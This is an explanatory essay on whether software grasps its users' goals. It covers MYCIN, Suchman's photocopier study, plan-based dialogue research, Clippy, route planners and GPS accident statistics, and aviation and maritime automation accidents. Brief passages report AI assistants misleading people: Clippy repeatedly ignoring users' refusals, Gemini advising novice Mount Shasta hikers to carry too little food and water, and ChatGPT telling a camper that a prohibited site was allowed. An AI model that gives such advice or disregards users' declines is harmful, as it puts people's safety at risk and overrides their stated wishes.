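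Within its field, MYCIN's advice still usually served the doctor's purpose, even though the program had no record of that purpose, because the physicians who supplied its rules had thought about survival when they chose the treatments. McCarthy also expected a doctor with a cholera patient to notice the diarrhoea and look elsewhere for how to treat it. When he asked experts whether doctors could safely have MYCIN on their own computers, some said yes, provided that someone kept it up to date. Others said it was nowhere near usable because it couldn't identify its own limitations. He suspected that the second group underrated doctors, since programmers tend to think their users are idiots. His cholera case was a thought experiment, so no patient was harmed, and MYCIN never went into routine use.

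### Suchman's photocopier

Xerox tried to build a large photocopier that would keep track of its user as well as its subject. In *On rereading*, Duguid (2013) summarises the idea that if users could not understand the machine, designers could make it understand them and guide them to the result they wanted. Customers had complained that the photocopier was too complicated, which baffled its designers. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, spent about twenty hours watching new users in offices and found them visibly confused. She was just as confused, and decided that she needed video.

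For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), Suchman filmed people using a copier with a computerised "expert help system" for the first time. Some worked in pairs, so she could hear them explain to each other what they thought was going on.

The help system first asked about the originals and the copies, for instance whether the original was a bound document. The answers selected a job, and each job had a plan that the designers had written. The screen showed the plan a few instructions at a time. The last instruction on each screen called for an action that a sensor could detect, such as closing a cover. When the sensor detected it, the program treated this as evidence that the user had understood and carried out everything on that screen, and moved on to the next screen.

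After each signal, the program worked back through its list from the final step until it found a step whose requirements the machine had met. This could make it look attentive. Two users copied a page, found that it was too big for the paper, and started again with the reduction feature. One predicted that the screen would soon offer the Start button, and it did, skipping the instructions they had already followed. But the program had no record of their first attempt. It skipped ahead because the cover was still closed, which it counted as ready to print. It would have shown the same screen if somebody had taken the document off the glass.

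In another session, two users wanted four copies of a document with several loose pages. On older copiers, people had to place pages on the glass one at a time. This copier had a document handler that took the whole stack. The instructions on the screen were to put in all the originals, but the users put in only the first page.

| What happened | For the users | For the help system |
|---|---|---|
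| Page one went into the handler | The first page is ready | The whole document is ready |
| They pressed Start and four copies came out | Page one is finished, so page two is next | The job is finished |
| They took out page one and put in page two | The next round can begin | Someone removed the original, and now there is an original in the handler |
| The screen told them to remove the original | They have just done that | The original is still there |

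One of the users had even asked aloud, "So it made four of the first?" Anybody who knew the machine would have recognised the mistake from that question and corrected it, but the help system had no microphone. She looked at the screen for an answer, read that the copies were finished, and took this as a yes. By the end, the users were waiting for the machine to copy page two, but the program's next step required them to clear the handler.

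Suchman found that users interpreted the copier's responses as they would a person's replies in conversation. They took a new instruction to mean that they had done the last step correctly, and a long silence to mean that they had not. The program's designers relied on these habits to make the instructions feel like a conversation, but a new instruction showed only that a sensor had changed state.

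The opposite mistake happened too. Two users who had asked for five two-sided copies of a bound document were alarmed when one copy came out. Nothing was wrong, because the copier first needed a loose master copy that it could feed through automatically. This time the program was producing what the users wanted, and the screen showed the correct next step. But the users wanted to know what had gone wrong, and the program had no way to detect that they thought anything had.

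Suchman recorded beginners doing tasks that she had chosen because they caused trouble, so her study shows in detail how breakdowns happened but not how often. She points out that a designer could have prevented the one with the loose pages by having the machine check for more than one sheet. She thought this missed the point, because the next misunderstanding would need a different check. She argued more broadly that people don't carry out plans the way programs do. They use a plan as a rough resource, along with whatever the situation turns up, and the details of what they intend often become clear only as they go. A program that assumes users are following a particular plan will therefore lose track of them when they depart from it, even if it picked the right plan at first.

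### Dreyfus, Winograd and Flores on background

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a member of Suchman's thesis committee, had been making a more general argument for years. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he considers someone betting on a horse race. She can usually get by with the horse's age, its past results, the jockey and a few other facts. But on a given day it might matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. No human bettor has a list of all such facts, but one who hears of the quarrel can see that it is relevant.

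Dreyfus argues that a rule about quarrels would hold only in some circumstances (perhaps this jockey rides best when angry), so a programmer who added one would need a further rule for recognising those circumstances, then another for applying that rule, and so on. He argues that people escape this regress because they are already involved in a situation, with a body, needs and practical skills. Some things stand out as important from the start, so people don't have to begin with neutral facts and work out which ones matter. He thought much of this background was know-how, which nobody could write down as a set of facts.

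Terry Winograd, who had written one of the most admired language programs of the early 1970s, came to a similar view. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores imagine someone asking whether there is any water in the refrigerator. The other person says yes and, when asked where, explains that it is in the cells of the aubergine. The answer is true, and would help someone worried about damp, but it is useless to someone who is thirsty. What counts as water depends on why the speaker wants to know, which is part of a background that neither person would normally think to state.

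Winograd and Flores thought that people notice what they take for granted mainly in breakdowns, when it stops working. A programmer has to decide in advance which objects and properties a program will deal with, so the program cannot take account of anything the programmer did not anticipate. MYCIN's failure to account for death is a clear case. McCarthy and Dreyfus could have agreed about the cholera patient and still disagreed about how to fix the problem. McCarthy thought the key problem in AI was finding better formal languages for stating common sense. Dreyfus thought that common sense did not consist of statements, so researchers were wrong to try to express it that way.

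### Giving a program a model of the traveller's plan

By then, some researchers had started to build programs that reasoned explicitly about what a user wanted. *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence* (Perrault, Allen and Cohen, 1978), by a group based mainly at the University of Toronto, takes most of its examples from the information desk of a railway station. In one, a passenger asks when the next train to Montreal leaves, and the clerk answers, "At 6:15 at Gate 7." The group wanted to explain, in enough detail for a computer, why the clerk mentioned the gate when the passenger hadn't asked about it.

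They treated speaking as a kind of action, with preconditions and effects. To inform someone of a fact, for instance, a speaker has to believe it, and the effect is that the hearer believes that the speaker believes it. Since people choose actions for their effects, a hearer can infer the purpose from the action. The passenger asks the clerk when the train to Montreal leaves, so she presumably wants to know. The clerk expects people at his desk to want either to board a departing train or to meet an arriving one. Knowing the departure time is a step towards boarding the train, so he infers that she wants to board it.

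Next, the clerk looks for obstacles in her plan. To board the train, she has to know when and where it leaves. Her question shows that she doesn't know the time, and he has no reason to think she knows the gate. He takes on her goal of getting past these obstacles and tells her the time and the gate.

This requires a careful representation of what the passenger knows. She surely believes that the train has some departure gate, which is different from knowing which gate it is. Perrault and colleagues capture the difference by the order of two symbols. If B stands for "the passenger believes that" and ∃x for "there is some x such that", the two states are:

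- B(∃x: the gate is x), she believes that there is a gate.
- ∃x: B(the gate is x), there is a particular gate that she believes to be the right one.

The clerk needs to mention the gate when the first is true and the second is not. The second form also lets a program record that someone else knows the gate when the program lacks that information. The program needs that record to decide whom to ask.

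The same reasoning applies to Grice's driver who has run out of petrol. If he asks for the nearest service station and it is closed, the helpful answer is that it is closed, because "two blocks east" would answer his question but mislead him. The reasoning also shows when to ask for clarification. A passenger who says "When is the Windsor train?" might want to travel to Windsor or to meet someone coming from there. The clerk can't tell which, so he checks that she means the train *to* Windsor before giving a time.

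Perrault and Allen, in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (1980), describe this kind of helpfulness as adopting another agent's goal and then trying to achieve it. In their example, a customer asks a shop assistant where the steaks are, and the assistant replies by asking how many he wants. They tested a working program by having it play the station clerk. The program took simple English sentences and identified what the speaker was doing with them, for instance that "Can you pass the salt?" can be a request for salt. One of its methods was to reject or extend any interpretation in which the speaker was trying to bring about something already true.

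This was an advance on MYCIN and the photocopier because the program represented the user's goal separately from the request, and the goal could change the answer. That directly answers part of McCarthy's complaint. But the designers had supplied the possible goals in advance, and there were only two, boarding a train and meeting one. A passenger who wants to reach Montreal before a hospital's visiting hours end may be better off on a bus. A human clerk who heard about the hospital might suggest the bus, but the program would send her to Gate 7.

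Perrault and colleagues acknowledged such limits. They considered only short conversations in which two parties cooperate on a single main goal, and they left out feelings and obligations. Their paper ends with the example of a shady businessman whose secretary tells him that the tax authorities are on the phone. He replies, "I'm not here." His meaning is clear, but they did not know how a program should work it out.

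Suchman doubted that success on narrow tasks would extend to broader ones. When a task is narrow, an analyst can declare what the user's goal must be, and she thought this only postponed the problem of finding out. Her photocopier example partly supports her, since the program could misinterpret a user even after she had told it exactly which job she wanted done. But unlike the Toronto program, it never reasoned about what its users believed, so it is a poor test of whether such reasoning could help.

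### Lumière and the Office Assistant

People using office software have many goals and rarely announce them. Microsoft's Lumière project, which Eric Horvitz and his colleagues began in 1993 and described in *The Lumière Project* (1998), tried to infer these goals from behaviour, using probabilities instead of firm conclusions. Suppose that ten of every hundred people working on a spreadsheet want to make a chart. Eight of those ten select some numbers and then search through the menus, but so do nine of the other ninety. Someone who does this therefore has an eight in seventeen chance of wanting a chart, or slightly under half. That is likely enough to justify having advice about charts ready, but not to justify assuming that the person wants one.

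Lumière's models combined many such clues, including whether the user opened one menu after another, paused after a burst of activity or undid a command, and what she typed when she asked for help. From these clues and her apparent skill, the prototype estimated what she was trying to do, what help would be useful and how likely she was to want any. It could then weigh the benefit of offering help against the disruption of interrupting her.

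The Office Assistant, best known for its animated paperclip, Clippy, arrived with Office 97. It used Bayesian methods from the Lumiere project to interpret users' questions, but Microsoft left out much of the rest. As Horvitz and his colleagues describe it, the shipped version used only a few recent actions, kept no lasting profile of users' skills, and did not combine their actions with the words they typed. It also dropped the estimate of whether they wanted help, and used fairly simple rules to determine when the character should pop up with a tip.

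Users of Microsoft's Office Assistant, an animated paperclip, complained that it interrupted them and never learned. Clifford Nass, a Stanford professor who studied how people treat computers, gives the standard example in *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop* (2010), written with Corina Yen. When someone types "Dear", the paperclip offers to help with the letter, no matter how many times she has declined. Microsoft switched the Assistant off by default in 2001 and later removed it.

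Clippy, the paperclip assistant in Microsoft Office, often correctly detected that a user was writing a letter. But help with the layout was no use to her if she wanted to write the letter in her own words or had already written hundreds. Her refusals were the best evidence the program could have had that she didn't want this help, but it didn't take them into account, and its repeated offers were irritating.

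Rules were certainly to blame for some of these failures, but not all of them, and the full Lumière system would not necessarily have been fine. McCarthy notes that MYCIN answered the name of any new bacterium with "unrecognized response" and had no entries for illness or death. Both complaints apply to programs whose authors have to list every concept by hand. Dreyfus aimed his regress argument, in which each rule needs another rule for applying it, at the same practice. A system that learns from examples doesn't need those written rules, but it may still learn the wrong lesson about what matters, and Dreyfus doubted that a network without human needs would generalise as people do.

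Suchman's criticism is that little of the user's situation reaches the machine, which can be true whether or not the machine follows rules. The Lumière team produced some of the best evidence for this before they built their models. They had human experts sit in another room, watch a user's screen and type advice, which the user believed came from an experimental help system. The experts could often work out what the user was doing, but they were frequently unsure and sometimes wrong. When they were wrong, users tended to take the advice seriously and try the features it mentioned. The experts saw this on the screen, took it as confirmation that they had guessed right, and kept giving advice about something the user had never wanted to do.

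## Does a navigation system know what its driver is trying to do?

Lumière had to infer what its users wanted, but a driver tells her navigation device where she wants to go by typing in an address. On most trips, the device needs no other information from her. Whether it knows what she is trying to do depends on how it uses that address.

### Finding the cheapest path

A route planner stores the map as a network of junctions and the stretches of road between them. A rule called the cost function gives each stretch a number, usually the time it takes to drive it in current traffic. Many devices also have a "shortest" setting that uses distance and an "eco" setting that uses fuel. The planner looks for the route whose stretches add up to the lowest total.

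It can't compare every possible route, because even a small town has far too many. The classic method, which the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, works outwards from the start:

1. Give the starting point a cost of zero, and leave the cost of every other junction blank.
2. Of the junctions not yet dealt with, take the one with the lowest cost so far, and treat that cost as final.
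3. For each road leading out of it, add the cost of the road. If the total beats the best known way of reaching the junction at the other end, record the new way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the cost of the destination is final, then trace the route backwards.

If one junction is four minutes from the driver's house and another is seven minutes away by a direct road, the method starts with the nearer junction, finds a two-minute road from there to the other one, and replaces the seven with a six. It can treat the shortest time as final because no road takes less than zero minutes, so going through a more distant junction can never be quicker. Commercial planners use much faster methods on maps of whole continents, but they solve the same kind of problem.

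A route planner therefore compares plans, which a thermostat doesn't do. But the only facts it uses about the driver are her starting point, destination and choice of cost function. Anything else she cares about affects the route only if it changes one of these.

### What the cost leaves out

Take an invented case. A driver can reach a town by a paved road in 60 minutes or by a dirt track in 45. The track carries a 2 per cent risk that the car will get stuck for 48 hours, which is 2,880 minutes, and the paved road carries no such risk. A planner that counts only driving time will choose the track. If it also counts the expected delay, which is the chance of getting stuck multiplied by the time lost, the comparison becomes:

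- Paved road: 60 minutes.
- Dirt track: 45 + (0.02 × 2,880) = 45 + 57.6 = 102.6 minutes.

The paved road is now clearly the better choice, and it would be even if the risk were much smaller. The track saves 15 minutes, so the two routes break even when the chance of getting stuck is 15 in 2,880, or about one in 190. Yet at a risk of 2 per cent, 98 of every 100 drivers who take the track arrive 15 minutes sooner, and most of them probably think the planner did well.

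Even the corrected sum counts two days in a desert only as a delay, like a very long traffic jam. A driver with a baby and one bottle of water would give those two days far more weight, while a driver with a four-wheel-drive car and a full water tank might reasonably take the track.

The planner can make the correction only if it has the 2 per cent figure for the road and its designer decided that getting stuck should count. If the map lists the track as an ordinary road, the risk comes out as zero. If the cost function includes only driving time, the risk makes no difference, however accurate the map is. In both cases the planner recommends the track and shows 45 minutes, and the driver can't tell whether the map or the cost function left out the risk.

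A cost function can also include things that matter to people other than the driver. *The Reason Why Google Maps Sometimes Gives You A Bad Route* (Roepel, 2026) describes a six-month test in ten American cities, in which Google steered some of its users away from 100 congested stretches of road. Speeds rose by 2 per cent and travel times fell by 0.7 per cent. The alternative roads were of a similar class and took about as long, so the rerouted drivers should have lost little. But a driver who thought an unfamiliar turn was for her own benefit may have been sent that way to help the people on the motorway.

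### A detour for cupcakes

In *The Normal Natural Troubles of Driving with GPS* (2012), Barry Brown and Eric Laurier analysed about nine hours of video from 15 ordinary journeys to see how drivers and their devices interact. They found five kinds of trouble: with the destination, the choice of route, the maps and sensors, the timing of instructions, and the device's inflexibility.

The last kind has the most to do with goals, and their example is a detour for cupcakes. People who leave the planned route to buy cupcakes still want to reach their destination, but they have added a stop. A passenger would know this from the conversation in the car. The device has only the car's position, which looks the same whether the driver has missed a turn or changed her mind, so it keeps directing her back to the route she deliberately left.

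Brown and Laurier object to the common picture of a docile driver who obeys the device and stops paying attention to the road. In their recordings, drivers had to interpret instructions, match them to what they could see, and decide when to ignore them. They see following a navigation device well as a skill, and the trouble they describe as normal, because drivers deal with it all the time. Fifteen journeys can't show how common docility is, and other research gives the picture some support. *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) cites an ethnographic study in which Leshed and colleagues found that drivers who used navigation devices were less engaged with their surroundings.

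The cupcake buyers knew what they were doing, so they could safely ignore a device that misread them. A device can do more harm when the driver has no better information than it does.

### What 158 news reports contain

Lin and colleagues studied the trips that went badly wrong. They asked police departments and national safety agencies in the United States and Germany whether anyone kept records of accidents involving navigation devices, and nobody did. So they used news reports, as public health researchers sometimes do to study rare events that no official source counts.

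They searched LexisNexis, a news database, for English-language stories published since 2010, and refined their search terms until they had 408 relevant articles. After removing opinion columns and repeat reports of the same event, they had 158 reports, each about a different incident.

Two members of the team, both with degrees in geography and computer science, then sorted the incidents by seriousness, type, weather, road surface, technological cause and several other features. They drew up the categories together, using ten articles, and both classified the same 40 articles to check that they agreed. Their agreement on technological cause was 0.79, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They divided the remaining articles between them.

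The reports describe 52 deaths, including those of two children, and another 23 incidents with serious injuries. More than half of the incidents involved no deaths or serious injuries. Ninety incidents were crashes, 31 left people stuck or stranded, and 25 were long detours. Seven drivers drove a long way on the wrong side of the road, and five incidents involved trespassing, including one where five men drove onto the grounds of a nuclear power plant and were suspected of terrorism.

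In 57 per cent of these crashes, a car hit something other than another vehicle, a cyclist or a pedestrian, compared with 15 per cent in a representative sample of American crashes. Many had hit a wall on a narrow road or the underside of a low bridge. This is roughly what you would expect if the devices were sending vehicles down roads that didn't suit them.

Of the drivers the team could classify, 78 per cent were away from their home area. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reports didn't give enough information to classify the driver in 37 per cent of incidents, and people use navigation devices more when they don't know the way. Visitors would therefore make up most of the list even if the devices were equally dangerous for everyone. But one visitor, who had driven her car into a swamp, said that the device had told her to take that road and she didn't know the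 area, "so I just thought it was okay". Other drivers probably reasoned the same way.

She took the recommendation to imply the road was passable, much as Grice's driver assumed the garage was open. The device had only calculated that the road was part of the best-scoring route. A British family with children made a similar inference in Australia. They believed their device had found a significant short cut, followed it onto an unsealed road that heavy rain had turned to mud, and spent four days there.

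The team's table of technological causes adds up to 120, because they left the cause blank when a report had too little detail.

| Technological cause | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Missing or wrong facts about a road | 64 |
| – physical characteristics, such as width or surface | 30 |
| – clearance height | 17 |
| – traffic rules | 5 |
| – temporary blockage | 3 |
| – ferry line recorded as a road | 3 |
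| – national border | 2 |
| – private land | 2 |
| – limits on a bridge | 2 |
| Unclear or badly presented instructions | 18 |
| Wrong route preference, or one the driver couldn't see | 18 |
| Wrong choice between similar place names | 8 |
| Place name linked to the wrong location | 7 |
| Missing or wrong objects on the map, such as a road | 5 |

News reports are a biased sample. Journalists prefer unusual events, and some studies have found that they over-report fatal ones, so the share of incidents with deaths is probably too high. Lin and colleagues also point to a bias in the other direction, because when a driver dies alone, there may be nobody left to explain that a device was involved. Almost all the articles came from five English-speaking countries. Nobody knows how many such incidents go unreported, or how many lives the devices save by getting people to a hospital or keeping them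 from getting lost, so we can't tell from the 52 deaths whether navigation devices make driving more dangerous overall.

### Missing facts or unshared goals?

At first sight, most of the incidents that Lin and colleagues collected don't fit Sloman and Fernbach's claim that people come to harm because they treat a device as if it shared their goals.

Missing or wrong facts about a road played a part in 64 incidents, and route preference in only 18. A human navigator who wanted the driver to arrive safely but had the same faulty map might have sent her down the same road. Other incidents had even less to do with goals. Of the incidents in which people died, 21 involved distraction, and in five of those the driver was using a feature that the trip didn't require. One of these drivers killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map, a death the device could not have prevented even by understanding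 perfectly where the driver was going and why.

Intentional detours support the same conclusion. The cupcake trip is a clear case of a device failing to keep up with what people want, and Lin and colleagues found no such incident in their collection.

In some cases the route was right but the instruction was unclear. One man was driving at night where a motorway slip road ran right beside a railway line. His device told him to turn right, and he turned onto the tracks. Ten kilometres later he jumped out before a train destroyed his car. Lin and colleagues think a feature called map matching probably contributed to three incidents of this kind. Because satellite positions are slightly inaccurate, the device moves the car on its screen to the nearest road. A driver on the railway would therefore have seen his car on the slip road, which would have given him the same kind of false reassurance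 that Suchman's users got from the photocopier. The man and his device had the same destination but lacked common ground about where he was.

A Canadian couple's trip through rural Nevada is the case that best fits Sloman and Fernbach's argument. The couple chose the "shortest path" setting on their device and followed it onto a road that was barely maintained. They got stuck, the ordeal lasted 49 days, and the husband died. The device had minimised distance, as the setting promised. The couple presumably chose the setting to shorten their journey, but they can't have wanted a shorter route that put their lives at risk. A friend planning their trip with the same instruction would have understood that it had limits.

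The drivers Brown and Laurier studied wanted more choice of route, which would let them tell the device more about what they wanted. The Nevada couple had a choice, but they couldn't tell from the word "shortest" what they were choosing. Lin and colleagues conclude that a device offering such options should at least warn people when a route leads through dangerous country.

Some of the incidents outside the route-preference category also involve goals. A group of skiers on their way to La Plagne, a resort in the Alps, ended up in Plagne, a town in the south of France, 715 kilometres away. The two names are nearly the same, and the device had no basis for choosing between them, but anyone who saw the skis being loaded into the car would have had good reason to pick the resort. Working out the purpose of the trip would have settled the destination. But the table has only eight incidents in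 which a device chose the wrong one of two similar names.

The strongest reply on Sloman and Fernbach's behalf concerns the 64 incidents with missing facts. Every one of those drivers wanted to arrive safely, but none of them typed that in, because the device has no field for it and people don't normally need to mention it. If the cost function counted only time or distance, nothing in the calculation represented that aim, so the planner didn't treat a gap in the map as a problem. A person who wanted the driver to arrive safely, and who noticed that the map didn't give the surface of a desert road, would have hesitated.

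A planner could also allow for facts missing from its map. A missing fact leads to a bad route only if the planner assumes that what it doesn't know is harmless. Suppose the map doesn't record the track's surface, but one in three such tracks is dirt, with the same 2 per cent risk as before. The expected delay is then a third of 57.6 minutes, or 19.2, and the expected time by the track is 64.2 minutes. The planner should still choose the paved road, even though it can't tell whether this track is dangerous.

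Lin and colleagues' figures don't show which reading is right, because the team was looking for problems engineers could fix and asked only what the technology had got wrong, not what the driver had wanted. Both readings can be true of the same accident. The planner couldn't recognise the danger because the map left out the road surface, and it treated the missing information as if there were no danger because safety wasn't part of its goal.

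This reply works better for stranded cars than for lorries under low bridges. A device made for cars can give a lorry driver a route that is safe for a car but not for a lorry. To protect him, the device would have to know what he was driving. Lin and colleagues found that missing road data was especially likely to cause trouble for lorries. They recommend that planners take account of vehicle type and weather, so that a saloon car isn't sent down a dirt road after a day of very heavy rain. A brother in the passenger seat wouldn't need either rule, because he would know that he was in a lorry and that it was raining.

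The reply also doesn't show that a device has to share a goal in the full sense to prevent these accidents. A designer could prevent them by adding a penalty for danger and for unknown roads. Sloman and Fernbach could accept this, since their worry is about the considerations that nobody thought of. In three of the incidents in the table, for example, the map recorded a ferry crossing as a road. A designer who has heard of this error can correct the map, but a passenger will object when the road runs into the water even without having heard of it.

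The driver can see the water too. Accidents in aircraft and ships also raise the question of why people with a clear view of the hazard still follow the machine, and looking only at the route planner can't answer it.

### A collapsed bridge and a desert short cut

Maps have improved since 2017, but the same kinds of failure still occur. On 19 November 2023, Google Maps offered people driving home from Las Vegas a short cut that turned out to be a dirt track in the Mojave Desert. Pujol (2026) reports in *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts* that Google apologised, and that a sheriff in Arizona was warning people about the app again in summer 2026. As in the invented example, the screen showed a shorter time and no sign of the risk. The planner looked for a way around a slow road, as the drivers wanted, but didn't account for their wish to get home in a working car.

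A lawsuit alleges a simpler failure, in which Google Maps directed a driver in North Carolina across a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier. Philip Paxson drowned on 30 September 2022 when his car went off the edge of the bridge, in the town of Hickory. He was driving home from his daughter's ninth birthday party through a neighbourhood he didn't know. *A man allegedly drove off a collapsed bridge* (Schoenbaum, 2023) describes the negligence suit that his family brought against Google a year later. State troopers reported that there were no barriers or warning signs, and the family is also suing several property companies that it says were responsible for the bridge and the land.

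If the allegations are right, Paxson wanted to go home and the device was directing him there, so it had hardly misunderstood him. But its map contained a bridge that no longer existed. A better grasp of his purposes wouldn't have helped unless the device also had a reason to doubt the map.

Google allegedly had such a reason. According to the family's suit, several people had told the company about the bridge. One of them, a Hickory resident, suggested a correction through the app in September 2020, and in November Google emailed her to confirm that it had received her report and was reviewing it. The suit claims that nothing further happened and that the directions stayed the same for almost two more years. A Google spokesperson told Schoenbaum that the company aimed to provide accurate routing information and was reviewing the lawsuit.

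### Telling the map why

A driver used to have no way to tell her route planner that she needed medicine by six. That has begun to change. In November 2025, Google announced that it was adding its language model Gemini to navigation in Google Maps, so drivers could ask aloud for things like a cheap restaurant along the way.

A combination of this kind could in principle handle the trip to the pharmacy. The driver says that she has to pick up medicine and that the pharmacy closes at six. The language model turns this into a search for pharmacies that will still be open when she arrives. The route planner calculates the travel time to each, as before, and the model suggests the best one. Her purpose has now affected the choice of destination, which it could not have done if she had entered only an address.

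Her brother did something harder, because he made his suggestion unprompted, halfway through the trip. To match him, the system would have to keep track of the deadline after giving its first answer, compare it with each new estimate of the arrival time, and alert the driver when the estimate was too late. It might also have to ask first whether she was collecting a prescription, because a different pharmacy is no use if the medicine is waiting at the original one.

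Adding a language model to a route planner wouldn't fill the gaps in its map. If no one has recorded that a road is dirt or that a bridge has collapsed, the planner still can't take that into account. The driver may find the gap harder to notice, though. When she types an address into a box, she can see that the address is all the device has. If she instead explains her errand and gets a sensible reply, she has more reason to think that the system is taking all of it into account, including the parts that never reach the route calculation.

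### Three hikers on Mount Shasta

People also plan trips with chatbots that have no route planner attached. At the end of August 2026, three novice hikers climbed Mount Shasta in California after relying heavily on Gemini for information about the route and what to pack. El-Bawab (2026) reports in *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* that they left their camp at 8,400 feet at 3 a.m. on Sunday, expecting an eight-hour ascent, and reached the summit at 7 p.m. The sheriff's office advises hikers to turn around at noon, wherever they are. The three came down in the dark, phoned the sheriff's office for directions, and wandered off the route into a canyon. One of them injured his knee. They spent the night in the canyon, and rangers reached them in the morning.

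The sheriff's office called the hikers' reliance on Gemini a "critical misstep" because it had advised them to bring far less food and water than they needed. Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI* (2026) adds that the hikers said Gemini had recommended simple carbohydrates over fats, which "take too long to digest". But the lead climbing ranger, Nick Meyers, thought the information "wasn't terrible" and partly blamed the hikers' poor mountain sense and bad decisions.

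The two judgments are compatible. An eight-hour ascent starting at three in the morning would have put the hikers on the summit at eleven, an hour before the turnaround time. Light, quickly digested food could be sensible for that climb, but it is a poor choice for one that takes twice as long and ends with a night in a canyon. People pack for a day that goes wrong because they want to come home safely. The news reports don't include the hikers' questions or Gemini's replies, so we can't tell whether Gemini left out the noon rule or mentioned it and the hikers ignored it.

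Gemini had much more information than a route planner has. The hikers had presumably told it what they wanted to do, so it probably understood their goal. The main difference with a human guide who had the same knowledge is that the guide would have been there. At noon, with the summit still seven hours away, a guide would have made them turn back, even though they had asked to reach the top. The hikers had to make that decision themselves, and as novices they were poorly prepared to do it. Under Sloman and Fernbach's implicit contract, the user watches for whatever the designer didn't foresee, which is hardest for people who know least about what to watch for.

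Meyers told Jefferson Public Radio that 2026 was the first year he had seen incidents involving AI on the mountain. The other two didn't require a rescue. One visitor was carrying an AI-generated map that Meyers described as "like really bad". A woman camping where it is prohibited said ChatGPT had told her she could. She had probably asked for a place to camp and assumed it would be legal, much as the driver in the swamp assumed that a recommended road would be passable. Three incidents on one mountain can't show how often chatbots mislead travellers, and nobody reports the trips that go well. Meyers suspects that AI advice gives inexperienced hikers a bit too much confidence in their skills. He recommends getting information from a ranger station or the local avalanche centre, and carrying more than one navigation tool.

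## Why do operators not notice when automation is pursuing the wrong goal?

The hikers on Mount Shasta knew too little about mountains to judge the advice they got. Pilots and ships' officers have years of training, instruments and colleagues beside them, yet some have also trusted a machine and hit a hillside or a sandbank. Their accidents are much better documented than drivers' because aircraft and large ships carry recorders and official investigators can spend years on a single case.

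### The automation paradox

Sloman and Fernbach explain such accidents by what they call the automation paradox. In their Nautilus extract, the explanation runs roughly as follows:

1. An automated system improves, so it fails less often.
2. Its operators depend on it more, which is reasonable, because it is nearly always right.
3. They lose focus and stop overseeing it. In the extreme case, flying an airliner could become as passive as watching television.
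4. Something unexpected happens, and the operators notice too late or don't know what to do.

Sloman and Fernbach add that automation can make a system less safe overall. That is possible, but it doesn't follow from these steps alone. Suppose a system fails on one trip in 100 and an alert operator catches nine failures in ten, so one trip in 1,000 ends in an accident. Now suppose an improved system makes her so inattentive that she catches only one failure in ten. If it fails once in 10,000 trips, accidents still drop to about one in 11,000, but if it fails once in 500 trips, they rise to about one in 560. The operator is equally inattentive in both cases, so whether the improvement makes trips safer depends on how much more reliable the system became.

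### Air Inter 148: an angle or a rate?

On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 was approaching Strasbourg in cloud and darkness. The crew wanted to descend towards the runway at an angle of 3.3 degrees. At an approach speed of 140 knots, an aircraft descending at that angle loses about 820 feet a minute. The autopilot instead took the aircraft down at 3,300 feet a minute, and about 45 seconds later the aircraft hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

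*Airbus A320-111*, a case study by the American aviation regulator, the FAA, explains how this could have happened. The autopilot accepted a descent either as an angle or as a rate. Pilots set both with the same control and read both in the same small window, and a button switched between them. In angle mode, the window would have shown "-3.3". In rate mode, it would have shown "-33", which meant 3,300 feet a minute. If the crew meant to set an angle but left the autopilot in rate mode, it correctly followed the rate they had entered.

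In its *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the French Commission of Investigation could not establish what caused the aircraft's steep descent. It considered a mix-up of modes or a wrongly set number "quite probable" and a fault in the control unit very improbable.

The mode appeared next to the number, and other instruments showed the nose pointing abnormally far down and the speed increasing. The Commission of Investigation gives several reasons why the pilots missed all this. A late change to their approach to the runway gave them a lot to do at once. They were also to one side of the approach path, so both concentrated on getting back to it and left the descent entirely to the autopilot. They communicated little and skipped many of the spoken checks that their manual required. The screens made this worse, because they gave the crew a detailed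 map of their horizontal position but no picture of their height above the ground ahead.

The captain had only 162 hours on the A320, but he could recognise a bad descent. Seven weeks earlier, when another A320 he was flying started to drop at 5,000 feet a minute, he overrode the autopilot. This time, about 30 seconds passed before he remarked that they needed to watch the descent, and by then they were only 1,000 feet above the ground.

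The Commission of Investigation recommended showing the chosen angle or rate on the pilots' main display, in units that nobody could confuse. The window on later A320s shows "-3300" for the same rate. A ground proximity warning system might also have saved the aircraft, but Air Inter had not installed one on its A320s. French regulations did not require it, and the airline had seen too many false alarms when it helped test early versions in the 1970s.

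### The Royal Majesty: on course on the screen

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes the cruise ship's voyage from Bermuda to Boston. The ship left at noon on 9 June 1995, and her officers meant to follow a planned route well east of the shallows around Nantucket. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to her satellite antenna came loose.

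The satellite receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using speed and compass heading. The estimate left out the wind and current pushing the ship sideways. The autopilot kept steering so that the *estimated* position stayed on the planned route, while the ship drifted west at an average of about half a knot, too slowly for anyone to feel. After more than 33 hours she was 17 miles off course, and she ran aground on a sandbank with 1,509 people aboard. Nobody was hurt, but the accident cost about $7 million.

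The receiver did signal the change. It chirped for one second and showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the officers' main console. It also marked the data it sent to the autopilot as invalid. But the autopilot did not check that mark, because its manufacturer's engineers had expected a receiver without satellite data to send blank fields or stop transmitting. The receiver also had a connection for a louder external alarm, which the installer had not used.

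The officers knew what "DR" meant, but all of them testified that they had not seen it. They seem to have relied on another alarm, which sounded if the receiver's position and the autopilot's dead reckoning differed by more than 200 metres. This alarm had warned them about poor satellite data before. But on this voyage both positions came from the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed however far the ship drifted.

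The master had his officers plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same satellite receiver. Johnson, Shea and Holloway, in *The Role of Trust and Interaction in Global Positioning System Related Accidents*, call this redundancy little more than "skin deep". A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, had the correct position when the ship grounded. Comparing the two systems regularly would have exposed the error, but over three and a half years the satellite receiver had given the officers little reason to check it.

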